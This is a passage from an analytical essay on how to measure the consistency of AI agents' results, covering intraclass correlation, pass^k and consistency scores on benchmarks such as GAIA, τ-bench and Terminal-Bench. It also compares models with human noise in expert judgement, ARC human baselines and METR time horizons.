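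Between-task variance is large when the model's success rate differs widely across tasks, and within-task variance is large when its results on the same task change between attempts. The steady and erratic agents both average 80% and have a total variance of 0.16, but all of it is between tasks for the steady agent and within tasks for the erratic one.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total that lies between tasks:

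$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in an agent's results that comes from differences between tasks. It equals the correlation between two attempts at the same task, so it is 1 for an agent that always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, and 0 for an agent with a 50% chance of passing every task. Psychologists and medical researchers have long used it to check whether a test gives people the same result twice. With only a few attempts per task, testers have to reduce their estimate of the between-task variation, because the tasks' observed success rates also differ by luck.

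The published figures for the two coding models allow a rough estimate of their ICCs. When testers rerun the same N tasks, the overall score has a variance of σ_w²/N. DeepSWE-preview's scores over ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. With N = 500, σ_w² is about 500 × 0.015², or 0.11, which is half its total variance of 0.23. Devstral-2's standard deviation was 1.1 points, so σ_w² is about 0.06, or roughly a quarter of its total. The ICCs are therefore around 0.5 and 0.75, though a standard deviation from ten runs is not precise.

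Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) at the search company You.com proposed in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* that testers report the ICC alongside accuracy. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants with three levels of difficulty. GPT-5 had a higher ICC at every level. The gap was largest on the 26 hardest questions, where GPT-4o had an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.304, while GPT-5 had an accuracy of 44.2% and an ICC of 0.629. The researchers concluded that GPT-5 was more reliable as well as more capable, and that single runs of GPT-4o on the hardest questions were "essentially unreliable".

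The ranking reverses if consistency is measured by the chance that two attempts at the same question give different results, which is twice the within-question variance. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o's total variance is only 0.066 × 0.934, or 0.062, and about 70% of that (0.043) lies within questions. GPT-5's total variance is 0.247, and about 37% of that (0.092) lies within questions. Two attempts therefore differ about 9% of the time for GPT-4o and 18% for GPT-5. GPT-4o's ICC is low mainly because it failed nearly every attempt, which left little room for differences between questions.

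Mustahsan and colleagues acknowledge that a low ICC may mean only that the tasks are similarly difficult, which undermines their advice to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. If an agent improved from 50% to 60% on every task, the improvement would be real even though its ICC would be zero both before and after. The ICC is more useful for judging whether one run of a particular benchmark is enough to distinguish hard tasks from easy ones.

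They also show how to spend a fixed number of attempts. If testers sample N tasks from a larger population and make n attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{Nn}$$

so adding tasks reduces both terms, while adding attempts reduces only the second. Suppose the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance and there is money for 400 attempts. Making four attempts at each of 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than making 40 attempts at each of ten. This advice applies to measuring the average. Testers who made one attempt at each of 400 tasks would get the best average of all and learn nothing about consistency. In the same study, the ICC settled after 8 to 16 attempts per question on the more structured tasks and needed at least 32 on complex reasoning.

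More attempts at the same tasks can add less information than more tasks. The same paper includes a simpler formula for the standard error, √(p̄(1−p̄)/Nn), which treats every attempt as if it were a new task. If the steady agent made ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, this formula would give a standard error of 1.3 points. The correct figure is 4 points, the same as after one attempt at each task, because the other nine add no information.

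### How far one run can mislead

Most published scores still come from a single run of a benchmark. In the ten-run experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, Qwen3-32B scored from 21.4% to 26.4% with one set of agent software. Two laboratories that each tested it once could have reported scores five points apart for the same system. Across the experiment's 12 combinations of model, software and temperature, the standard deviation of the score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

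They calculated how many times testers would need to run each of two agents to detect a real difference between them. The figures below assume a 5% chance of declaring a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| Real difference | Standard deviation 0.7 points | 1.5 points (the median) | 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
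| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

The numbers come from a standard formula, in which each agent needs about 15.7 × s²/d² runs to detect a difference of d when the standard deviation is s. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. The figures also assume a benchmark of 500 tasks. With 50 similar tasks, the variance of the score would be ten times as large, and detecting a two-point difference at the median would take nearly 90 runs instead of nine.

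Repeated runs, however many, show only which agent is better on the tasks tested. To generalise to other tasks, testers also have to account for the variance between tasks. For DeepSWE-preview, the choice of 500 tasks alone would give a standard error of about 1.5 points, as much as the random variation in a single run's score.

If two agents attempt the same tasks, testers can compare their results task by task. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one agent solved and the other didn't. If agent A alone solves 40 tasks and agent B alone solves 30, the test statistic is (|40 − 30| − 1)²/70, or about 1.16. It would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level, so A's ten extra successes could easily be luck.

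### Fifty professional tasks, run five times

Newer models also give unstable results on longer tasks. Sediqin and colleagues tested agents on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark that uses scripts to grade long professional tasks against experts' work. They ran each model five times on 50 tasks and sorted each run's score into one of three bands (pass, partial or fail). They counted a task as varied if a model's five scores on it fell in more than one band. They excluded runs that failed for outside reasons, such as a crashed test environment.

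| Model | Tasks that varied | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 9.8–30.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 12.8–35.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 24.0% | 14.3–37.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28.0% | 17.5–41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.0% | 33.0–59.6% |

Three models added later fell in the same range: Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 28%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 38% and Grok 4.7 at 40%. The team also analysed five public leaderboard runs per task for five models on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 66 command-line tasks scored only as pass or fail. Between 27% and 42% of tasks passed in some runs and failed in others.

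The intervals overlap so much that they hardly support a ranking, except perhaps for placing Sonnet 4.6 at the bottom, and even that is doubtful. The team had also run Sonnet 4.6 five times on the 87 tasks from which they drew the 50, and results varied on only 25.3% of those. At that rate, about 13 of the 50 tasks should have varied, but 23 did, even though both sets of runs used the same configuration. If the lower rate is closer to the truth, Sonnet 4.6 belongs in the middle of the table. The team reports both results and warns that five runs give only a sample of a task's stability.

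On the larger set, the variance of Sonnet 4.6's scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them. This makes the ICC 0.78, so a little over a fifth of the variation came from rerunning the same task. Very few tasks contributed to this variation between runs. The standard deviation over five runs was only 0.007 for the median task, but 0.350 for the tasks that varied. Sonnet 4.6 passed on 19.3% of individual runs. It passed 24 of the 87 tasks at least once and 12 of them all five times, for a pass@5 of 27.6% and a pass^5 of 13.8%. Raising the 19.3% average pass rate to the fifth power would have given a pass^5 of 0.03%.

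The recorded scores came from a separate, earlier run of each task. When a task with a recorded pass varied across repeats, its average was always lower than the recorded score, by 0.12 to 0.31 depending on the model. Recorded failures that varied rose by 0.27 to 0.67. This is partly inevitable, since scores at either end of the scale can only move toward the middle. Over all tasks the changes nearly cancelled, to 0.03 or less, so an overall average hides them. But anyone who selects an agent's recorded successes, for a demonstration or a list of tasks to hand over, will include some that were lucky.

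The share of varied tasks has its own weaknesses. It rises with the number of runs. A task that an agent solves 90% of the time has a 41% chance of varying over five runs and a 65% chance over ten. Even a tiny change in score counts as variation if it crosses a boundary between bands. The measure also compares the repeats only with one another, so it classes one task as stable even though Gemini 3.6 Flash had one recorded score of 1.0, a perfect pass, and scored zero on all five repeats.

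### A consistency score that counted unanimous tasks

The Princeton team behind *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* wanted a measure of consistency that would not depend on how accurate an agent was. According to Princeton's *Methodology*, a web page that sets out the formula from the paper's early version, they made K attempts at each task, took the share that succeeded, p̂, and the sample variance of the results, s², and calculated

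$$C = 1-\frac{s^2}{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})+\varepsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. They set any negative result to zero and averaged C over the tasks. The idea was to compare the variation in an agent's results with the maximum possible at its success rate.

But with yes-or-no results, the ratio is the same for every task that has both successes and failures. If a task has Kp̂ successes, each differs from the mean by 1 − p̂, and each of the K(1 − p̂) failures differs from it by p̂. The squared differences add up to

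$$K\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})^2 + K(1-\hat{p})\hat{p}^2 = K\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$$

The sample variance is this sum divided by K − 1. Dividing the variance by p̂(1 − p̂) gives K/(K − 1) for any p̂ other than 0 or 1. With five attempts, this ratio is 1.25, so C is −0.25, which is set to zero. If all the attempts agree, the variance is zero and C is 1. The average C is therefore the share of tasks on which all K attempts agree.

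An agent that succeeds four times out of five gets the same score on that task, zero, as one that succeeds three times out of five. The score can also rise just because the agent has become more accurate. If its success probability on a task is 0.8, five attempts will all agree 33% of the time, compared with 77% if the probability is 0.95.

The published scores fit the derivation. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 13 agents on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the half of the original airline tasks that remained after an audit for errors. Each of the 13 consistency scores, such as 0.77, 0.65 and 0.31, is a whole number of tasks divided by 26, rounded to two decimal places. Only about a quarter of two-decimal numbers between 0 and 1 can be produced this way, so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

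We can use this score to update the τ-bench results. The most accurate agent succeeded on 108 of its 130 attempts (83.1%), and on 20 of the 26 tasks all five attempts had the same result. It succeeded between one and four times on each of the other six tasks, so those account for 6 to 24 of the successes. The remaining successes came from tasks it solved on all five attempts. There must be between 17 and 20 of these, which puts its pass^5 between 65% and 77%. This is far above GPT-4o's pass^8 of under 25% in 2024, but the comparison is rough because the tasks are different and five successes in a row are easier than eight.

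The page also lists two agents with similar accuracy, 80.8% and 78.5%. The five attempts agreed on 17 tasks for the first and 13 for the second. Another agent succeeded on only 32.1% of attempts, but its attempts agreed on 18 tasks, and most of that agreement must have been on failures.

Rabanser and colleagues have since replaced the formula, and they credit readers with finding a mistake in the earlier calculation. The current version of their paper, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, averages (2p̂ − 1)² over the tasks. With five attempts, a task now scores 1 if all agree, 0.36 if four agree and 0.04 if three agree, so a task gets some credit when its results are nearly unanimous. With many attempts, the score is approximately one minus twice the chance that two attempts at the same task have different results.

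The new score still depends on accuracy. If an agent has the same success probability p on every task, its expected score is

$$(2p-1)^2+\frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

With five attempts, the expected consistency score is 0.49 for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and 0.85 for one that succeeds 95% of the time. The score also depends on the number of attempts, because small samples make results look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score zero, but its expected score with five attempts is 0.2. Comparisons therefore need the same number of attempts, and preferably agents of similar accuracy. The paper describes its metrics as independent of raw accuracy, which is too strong for this one.

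### When there is no answer key

Many real tasks have no agreed right answer, or grading them costs too much. Testers can still find out whether a model's attempts agree. Suppose a model sorts the same customer complaint ten times, and files it under billing seven times, delivery twice and fraud once. The entropy of these answers is

$$H = -\sum_a f_a \log_2 f_a$$

where f_a is the share of attempts that gave answer a. Here it is 1.16 bits. It would be zero if all ten answers were the same and 3.32 if all ten were different. With few attempts, entropy tends to come out too low, since rare answers may not have appeared yet.

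Disagreement is easier to interpret. It is the probability that two attempts, picked at random, give different answers. Ten attempts make 45 pairs, of which 21 agree on billing and one agrees on delivery. The remaining 23 disagree, so disagreement is 51%. When there are only two possible results, disagreement equals pass@2 minus pass^2. In the medical task that GPT-5.6 Sol solved three times out of five, that is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, which matches the six of ten pairs that disagree.

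A flip rate is the share of tasks on which the decision changes when testers run the same list of tasks twice. Two runs of the web-building agents described earlier had a flip rate of 11.5% between pass and fail. Testers can also calculate a flip rate for decisions that nobody has graded, such as whether to approve a loan. The measure needs only two runs, but it can't reliably identify which tasks are unstable, because an unstable task will often give the same result twice. If the second run uses a reworded prompt, the flip rate also includes the effect of the wording, and testers need the rate for identical prompts to separate that effect from the variation between identical runs.

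Free text is harder to compare because two summaries may make the same point in different words, and counting them as different answers would exaggerate the inconsistency. Testers can group answers by meaning and then calculate the entropy of the groups, a method known as semantic entropy. They often use another language model to do the grouping, and its mistakes affect the result.

Agents can also reach the same result in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues score two runs on how often the agent uses each type of action and, separately, on the order of the actions. To compare order, they count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other and divide by the length of the longer one. If an agent looks up an order, checks the policy and issues a refund in one run, but skips the policy check in the other, the distance is 1/3 and the consistency is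 0.67. Both runs may end in the correct refund, but an auditor would want to know that one skipped the check. A third score covers variation in cost, time and the number of actions, which affects budgets even when every attempt succeeds.

The 13 agents on τ-bench scored between 0.82 and 0.89 for the mix of actions and between 0.70 and 0.79 for their order, much narrower ranges than the 0.31 to 0.77 for outcomes. An agent can evidently take similar steps each time and still get different results. Calculating the two action scores does not itself require an answer key, but in practice Princeton compares actions only in successful runs, and identifying those runs requires one.

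None of these measures can detect a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. They are best used as warnings, because if two attempts give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong.

### How many clean attempts a claim needs

Suppose a system has never failed in n attempts. If its true failure rate is q, and the attempts are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, it is very close to

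$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a claim about a success rate, with no failures allowed, testers need:

| Claimed success rate | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.999% | about 300,000 |

Many studies can record at most five successes in a row for a task, a result compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Supporting a claim of 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 attempts if none fail and about 4,700 if one does. A system that only just meets that standard, with a true success rate of exactly 99.9%, has only a 5% chance of completing 2,995 attempts without a failure. It would need a success rate of nearly 99.98% to have an even chance.

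The attempts also have to match the claim. Three thousand clean attempts at one task show that the system is dependable on that task. For a claim about a whole type of work, testers should ideally use 3,000 different tasks. If they instead make ten attempts at each of 300 tasks, the attempts at any one task will tend to succeed or fail together, and the evidence is weaker. As a rough guide, N tasks with n attempts each are worth

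$$\frac{Nn}{1+(n-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

independent attempts. With Sonnet 4.6's ICC of 0.78, those 3,000 attempts would be worth about 374. A clean record would then put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.8%, not 0.1%.

Such tests use many tokens when the tasks are long. The 60,000 software-repair attempts by Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.6 billion tokens, or about 430,000 per attempt. At that rate, testing a claim of 99.9% reliability once would take about 1.3 billion tokens. Testing a claim of 99.999% would take about 128 billion, five times as many as their whole experiment used. Testers would have to start again after any model update that might change the failure rate.

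## How consistent people are

People vary more than they expect to. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company whose underwriters independently priced the same five fictitious customers. Their premiums for the same customer typically differed by 55%, about five times what most of the underwriters and their executives had predicted.

Kahneman and his co-authors use "noise" for unwanted variation in judgements of the same problem, and divide it into three parts. Level noise arises because some people are stricter or more generous than others on every case. Stable pattern noise arises because people react differently to particular cases, as when one underwriter worries about old wiring and another about flooding. Occasion noise arises within one person, who may judge the same case differently on another day because of mood, tiredness or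 the weather. If the three parts are independent, the variance of judgements on a case is

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_{\text{level}}^2+\sigma_{\text{pattern}}^2+\sigma_{\text{occasion}}^2$$

Two people's judgments of the same case differ because of all three parts, but if one person judges it twice, having forgotten the first time, the judgments differ only because of occasion noise. Variation between reruns of a model corresponds to occasion noise, because the same "judge" answers each time. Differences between people correspond to differences between models.

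Testers often compare the differences between a model's reruns with the differences between people, because that data is much easier to collect. They need to test each person only once, whereas testing someone twice means waiting until they have forgotten the case. But this comparison makes the model look too consistent. Kahneman and his co-authors tentatively think that occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgments of the same case, is often a small share of the total. If it made up a fifth of the variance, two people would typically differ √5, or about 2.2, times as much as one person differs from themselves. A model whose reruns differed as much as two people do would then seem as consistent as a person but be 2.2 times as noisy.

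The usual benchmarks for agreement have the same problem. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had models grade the same texts three times and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It compared the results with 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement. But researchers mostly use alpha to check whether different people label material the same way, and one person's agreement with themselves should be higher. The models fell short even of 0.8 when judging chatbots' answers. The most reliable, Qwen 3, scored 0.563 and gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

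Occasion noise in people isn't a perfect match for variation between a model's reruns either. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that the model's variation comes from random sampling, rounding and silent updates rather than mood and fatigue. A person also never meets a case in exactly the same circumstances. One study of 682 real admissions decisions, which Kahneman and his co-authors cite, found that college officers gave more weight to applicants' academic strengths on cloudy days. Rerunning the model with small, irrelevant changes around the task would be a closer match, and would test its robustness as well as its consistency.

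### Seeing the same case twice

To measure occasion noise, researchers hide repeated cases among new ones. *Percentage density, Wolfe's and Tabár's mammographic patterns*, a study of breast density, had three readers blindly reassess 37 mammograms mixed in with others. Two readers did this after three months and the third after 18 months.

In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen asked seven experienced software consultants to estimate how many hours they would need for each of 60 changes to a system, in three sessions about a month apart. Six of the changes appeared twice. The researchers assumed that nobody would notice the repeats among so many tasks, but did not check. For each repeated change, they divided the higher of a consultant's two estimates by the lower, so estimates of 10 and 15 hours differ by 50%.

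The median difference between a consultant's two estimates of the same task was 50%, and the mean was 71%. Every consultant at least doubled or halved their estimate on one of the six tasks, and one estimated 80 hours for a change and later 30 hours for the same change. Some of this variation cancels out when a project plan adds up many estimates, but the totals for the six tasks still differed by 36%. The result comes from only 42 pairs of estimates and may not apply to larger projects.

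Grimstad and Jørgensen published every estimate, so we can also compare different consultants' estimates of the same task. Within the same round, the median difference between two consultants is 100%, twice the difference within one person. A model whose reruns differed by 75% would look steadier than these consultants if we used the differences between colleagues, but less steady if we used a typical consultant's own repeats. Grimstad and Jørgensen knew of a study in which 14 project leaders had estimated the same project at 28 person-months on average, with a standard deviation of 18. They did not treat that spread as a measure of anyone's inconsistency, because the leaders may have understood the project differently.

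Doctors' readings of scans vary too. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists checked 65 lung scans for abnormal changes, then read the same scans again. They contradicted their own first readings on 11, 14, 15 and 21 scans, or 17% to 32% of the time. If any of them recognised a scan, their true inconsistency was probably higher. They agreed with themselves more than with each other. On kappa, another score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, they scored 0.48 to 0.83 against their own first readings and 0.36 to 0.73 against their colleagues' readings. These kappas seem too high for the counts if the radiologists could only choose between normal and abnormal, so it is safer to rely on the counts. In a study of breast ultrasound, *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon*, two observers reread the images and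 had kappas of 0.64 and 0.83 against their own first readings for the final category.

When rerun, the web-building agents described earlier changed between pass and fail on 11.5% and 12.7% of tasks, less often than any of the four radiologists changed their minds. This doesn't show that the agents are more consistent than radiologists, because a set of scans with many borderline cases would make anyone look inconsistent, and the agents might do much worse on scans. But it does show that people's judgments can also vary a lot between attempts.

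### People and models on the same questions

Few studies give people and models the same items repeatedly. One of them, *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), compared people's scores on repeated personality questionnaires with those of GPT-4o, a DeepSeek model, Llama 3.1 8B and ChatGLM3-6B over 100 runs each. The variance of an individual person's scores was close to zero. The models' scores varied far more, and rewording the questions affected their scores more than people's.

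We can't safely generalise from this to work. People have a settled view of whether they are tidy or shy and may remember their previous answers, while a model starting afresh has no earlier answer to stay consistent with. Two of the four models were also very small, and all four are now old. The consultants in the Norwegian experiment had no settled view of how long a database change would take, and their estimates varied widely. People's consistency depends heavily on the task. Grimstad and Jørgensen mention earlier research in which weather forecasters were far more consistent than stockbrokers.

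### Routine actions in nuclear plants

People make far fewer errors in routine actions than in difficult judgements. Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants need the probability that an operator will get a given action wrong, called the human error probability. Their best-known source is Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook, which sets out a method called THERP. For operators following a short written list, it gives the chance of leaving out a step as about 1 in 1,000 if they tick off each item and about 3 in 1,000 if they don't.

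Many such figures began as expert judgement, because plants had few records of how often people made mistakes. Preischl and Hellmich (2013), in *Human error probabilities from operational experience of German nuclear power plants*, aimed to check and extend the THERP figures with real data. They took errors from the event reports that German plants file with the authorities, and worked out how many times staff had performed certain tasks. Preischl and Hellmich added 30 more estimates in 2016. GRS, a German reactor safety organisation, collected more than 100 suitable samples this way.

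The rate is essentially the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities, but simple division gives zero for a task on which nobody has yet made a mistake. The German researchers used Bayesian statistics, which combine the record with a starting assumption about the rate. With one common neutral assumption, k errors in m opportunities give an estimate of

$$\frac{k+0.5}{m+1}$$

so a task that staff had performed 500 times without error would have an estimated error probability of about 0.1%, not zero.

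An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is equivalent to the 99.9% reliability that Rabanser and his co-authors considered the minimum for unsupervised, high-stakes work. That rate applies to a single step, though, so it can't be compared with an agent's success rate on a whole task. Someone who makes independent errors at that rate would complete a 50-step procedure without a slip about 95% of the time. Event reports may also omit mistakes that somebody caught in time, which would make the rates look lower. Each rate is an average over many staff, so it doesn't show whether everyone slips occasionally or a few people make most of the errors.

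### A person's second try

Ticking items off a list is a small example of how people reduce their own variation. In real work, they also look up what they did last time, check the result, ask a colleague or turn down a job they can't do. Organisations add further safeguards. In English breast screening, for example, two people read each mammogram independently. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) analysed these paired readings for 401,682 women.

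Memory also makes a person's second attempt different from a model's. *H-ARC* (2024) measured how well people solve the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, where a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. On the evaluation set, people solved 47.8% of puzzles on the first attempt, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three. So when people failed on the first attempt, they solved the puzzle on the second about 24% of the time. Only about 8% of the wrong second and third answers repeated an earlier one. A model that starts afresh has no record of its first answer, so it can't rule that answer out. The rise from 47.8% to 60.2% therefore measures how well people recover from a mistake, while a model's rise from pass@1 to pass@2 measures how much its independent attempts vary.

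Testing a model with fresh restarts can underestimate how well it would perform in use, where it might have notes from earlier jobs, a record of past decisions and software that tests its work. Laboratory studies can underestimate people in the same way. Grimstad and Jørgensen's consultants worked through a booklet in a fixed order, couldn't revise earlier estimates and had the system's documentation but not its source code. In their own offices, they could have looked up the estimate they gave a month before. Grimstad and Jørgensen still suspect that real estimates are at least as inconsistent, because the study's task descriptions were clearer than usual and the larger tasks produced larger differences.

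Fresh restarts and blind repeats show how much a model or a person varies without help. But the argument from cost is about whether a model can take over a role, so to assess it, testers should let both sides use their normal safeguards and count what those safeguards cost, including the second reader's wages and the computing time for the model's checks.

### A human score of 100%

ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, has the same kind of puzzle. The launch results table from ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the benchmark, listed human scores of 100% for "at least 2 humans" and 60% for the average test-taker. The way the foundation selected puzzles guaranteed the 100%, which is not any one person's success rate. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), about nine or ten people tried each puzzle on average, and the foundation dropped any puzzle that fewer than two of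 them solved within two attempts.

A group can reach nearly 100% even if its members often fail. If each person has a probability p of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least two out of n people solve it is

$$1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

For nine people, this gives:

| Chance that one person solves the puzzle | Chance that at least two of nine do |
|---|---|
| 10% | 23% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 40% | 93% |
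| 60% | 99.6% |

Nine people who each solve 60% of the puzzles would therefore look almost perfect as a panel. Some very hard puzzles will also pass the filter by luck, since there is nearly a one-in-four chance that at least two of the nine will solve a puzzle that only a tenth of people can solve.

A model that scores 80% on these puzzles beats the average test-taker, who scores 60%, but falls 20 points short of the "human" score of 100%. It does worse only than people who score well above the average, but someone who sees only the "human" score will conclude that it does worse than people in general.

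Even people's average score depends on how it is calculated. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025, revised January 2026) that people solved 62% of the test grids they attempted across the whole pool, including puzzles left out of the final benchmark. For the final benchmark, they give 66% by grid and 75% by puzzle. The launch table also lists people's average on ARC-AGI-1 as 64.2%, apparently with two attempts, but *H-ARC* gives 64.2% as the average within three attempts and 60.2% within two.

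The newer *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also from the ARC Prize Foundation, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The foundation describes it as 100% solvable by humans, again because at least two people completed every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. People completed the game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of the 14 who tried another did.

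A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. The foundation first compared models with the second-best player on each level, but switched to the median after finding that a lucky early choice could distort the comparison. The median includes only players who completed the level, so a model that scores 100% has matched the typical successful player on every level, including late levels that many people never reached. The foundation also left out sessions in which people rushed through and abandoned the harder games for easier ones. This was reasonable because they seemed to have misunderstood the payment scheme, but avoiding hard tasks can also be useful, as when an employee turns down work they would get wrong.

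Other benchmarks also pool human results. In *ARCANA* (October 2026), a test of analogical reasoning, people averaged 69%, and the human score rises to 96% if a task counts as solved when two participants solve it. *VISTA* (October 2026) uses three benchmarks, each with a different human reference: the median number of moves among players who finished a level, the median score among everyone who played, and the average accuracy of 16 adults with university degrees. A reader could easily assume that "human level" means the same thing in all three.

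None of these figures measures how consistent a person is, because none comes from the same person repeating a task as if for the first time. If six out of ten people solve a puzzle, those six might solve it every time, or all ten might have a 60% chance on each attempt.

### Like for like

A fair comparison uses the same statistic on both sides:

| Measurement of people | Matching measurement of models |
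|---|---|
| Average share of tasks a person solves within two attempts | The model's average within two attempts, with the same feedback after a failure |
| Share of tasks that at least two of nine people solve | Share that at least two of nine different models solve |
| How often one person changes their answer on a case they have forgotten | How often one model changes its answer on a rerun |
| How often two people disagree | How often two models disagree |

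Nine reruns of one model are a poor substitute for nine people, because the reruns tend to fail on the same tasks. Counting the best of five runs raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on the professional tasks described earlier from 19.3% to only 27.6%. In H-ARC, where people had three attempts at each task, counting a task as solved if anyone solved it raised the score from 64.2% to 98.8%. The tasks and group sizes differ, so this is only weak evidence that people's failures overlap less than a single model's.

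Recent guidance on human baselines would prevent some of the confusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them. It also asks for the conditions of the human test and any important differences from the model's test. Developers have to justify summarising people's results with anything other than the average or the statistic they used for the model. For example, a developer who compared a model's average with a pooled human score of 100% would have to explain why.

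To compare consistency, testers would also need to retest the same people. They could give professionals a long list of cases from their own field, repeat some of them a few months later among new ones, and run the models on the same list twice. They could calculate how often each person and each model changed an answer, and compare only people and models with similar accuracy. The professionals' time would be the largest expense, but Grimstad and Jørgensen needed only seven people for three half-days each.

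## How success falls as tasks get longer, for models and for people

Models and people both fail more often on long tasks than on short ones. Two workers with the same average on a mixed list of tasks may differ greatly on the longest ones, so the argument from cost depends partly on how quickly success falls with length. Much of the evidence comes from METR, which estimates models' time horizons, because it has had skilled people attempt many of the same tasks as models.

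### From attempts to a time horizon

METR starts by estimating how long each task takes a skilled person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so a task that took one person one hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. If no one succeeded at a task, a researcher estimates its length. METR's periodically updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compares these people to new hires or freelancers, who are usually slower than someone who already knows the project.

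A model then attempts each of about 230 tasks, typically six to eight times, and METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure. It fits a curve that gives the probability of success, p, on a task of length t:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the time horizon at any success rate:

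$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When p is 0.5, the term in brackets is 1, so the horizon is h. When p is 0.8, the term is 1/4. The 50% and 80% horizons are closer together when the curve is steeper.

A horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model can work by itself. In a post for METR (2026), one of the original METR study's main authors lists confusing the two as a common misreading. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Testers also can't make a long task by stringing short ones together. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

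### Half the tasks or half the attempts

A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length could mean that a model always completes half the tasks and always fails the rest, or that it has an even chance of completing each one. METR says the reality is between the two, and gives the example of GPT-5, released in August 2025, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

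Even if every task in the mixed third were a coin toss for GPT-5, two attempts at a randomly chosen task would give different results only about one time in six, compared with half the time if all the tasks were coin tosses. At least two-thirds of the variation in GPT-5's results at this length therefore comes from differences between tasks. This estimate is rough because a model that solves a task 90% of the time still has a 53% chance of solving it six times in a row and so appearing never to fail.

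The time horizon doesn't identify which tasks belong to the first third, since the curve uses nothing about a task except its length.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party summary, lists horizons from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026. The brackets give 95% intervals, and the last column is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
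|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4 h) | 49 min (21–105 min) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6 h) | 66 min (32–132 min) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6 h) | 70 min (27–170 min) | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6 h) | 90 min (52–159 min) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8 h) | 54 min (24–109 min) | 6.3 |
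| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1 h) | 186 min (about 96–402 min) | 5.6 |

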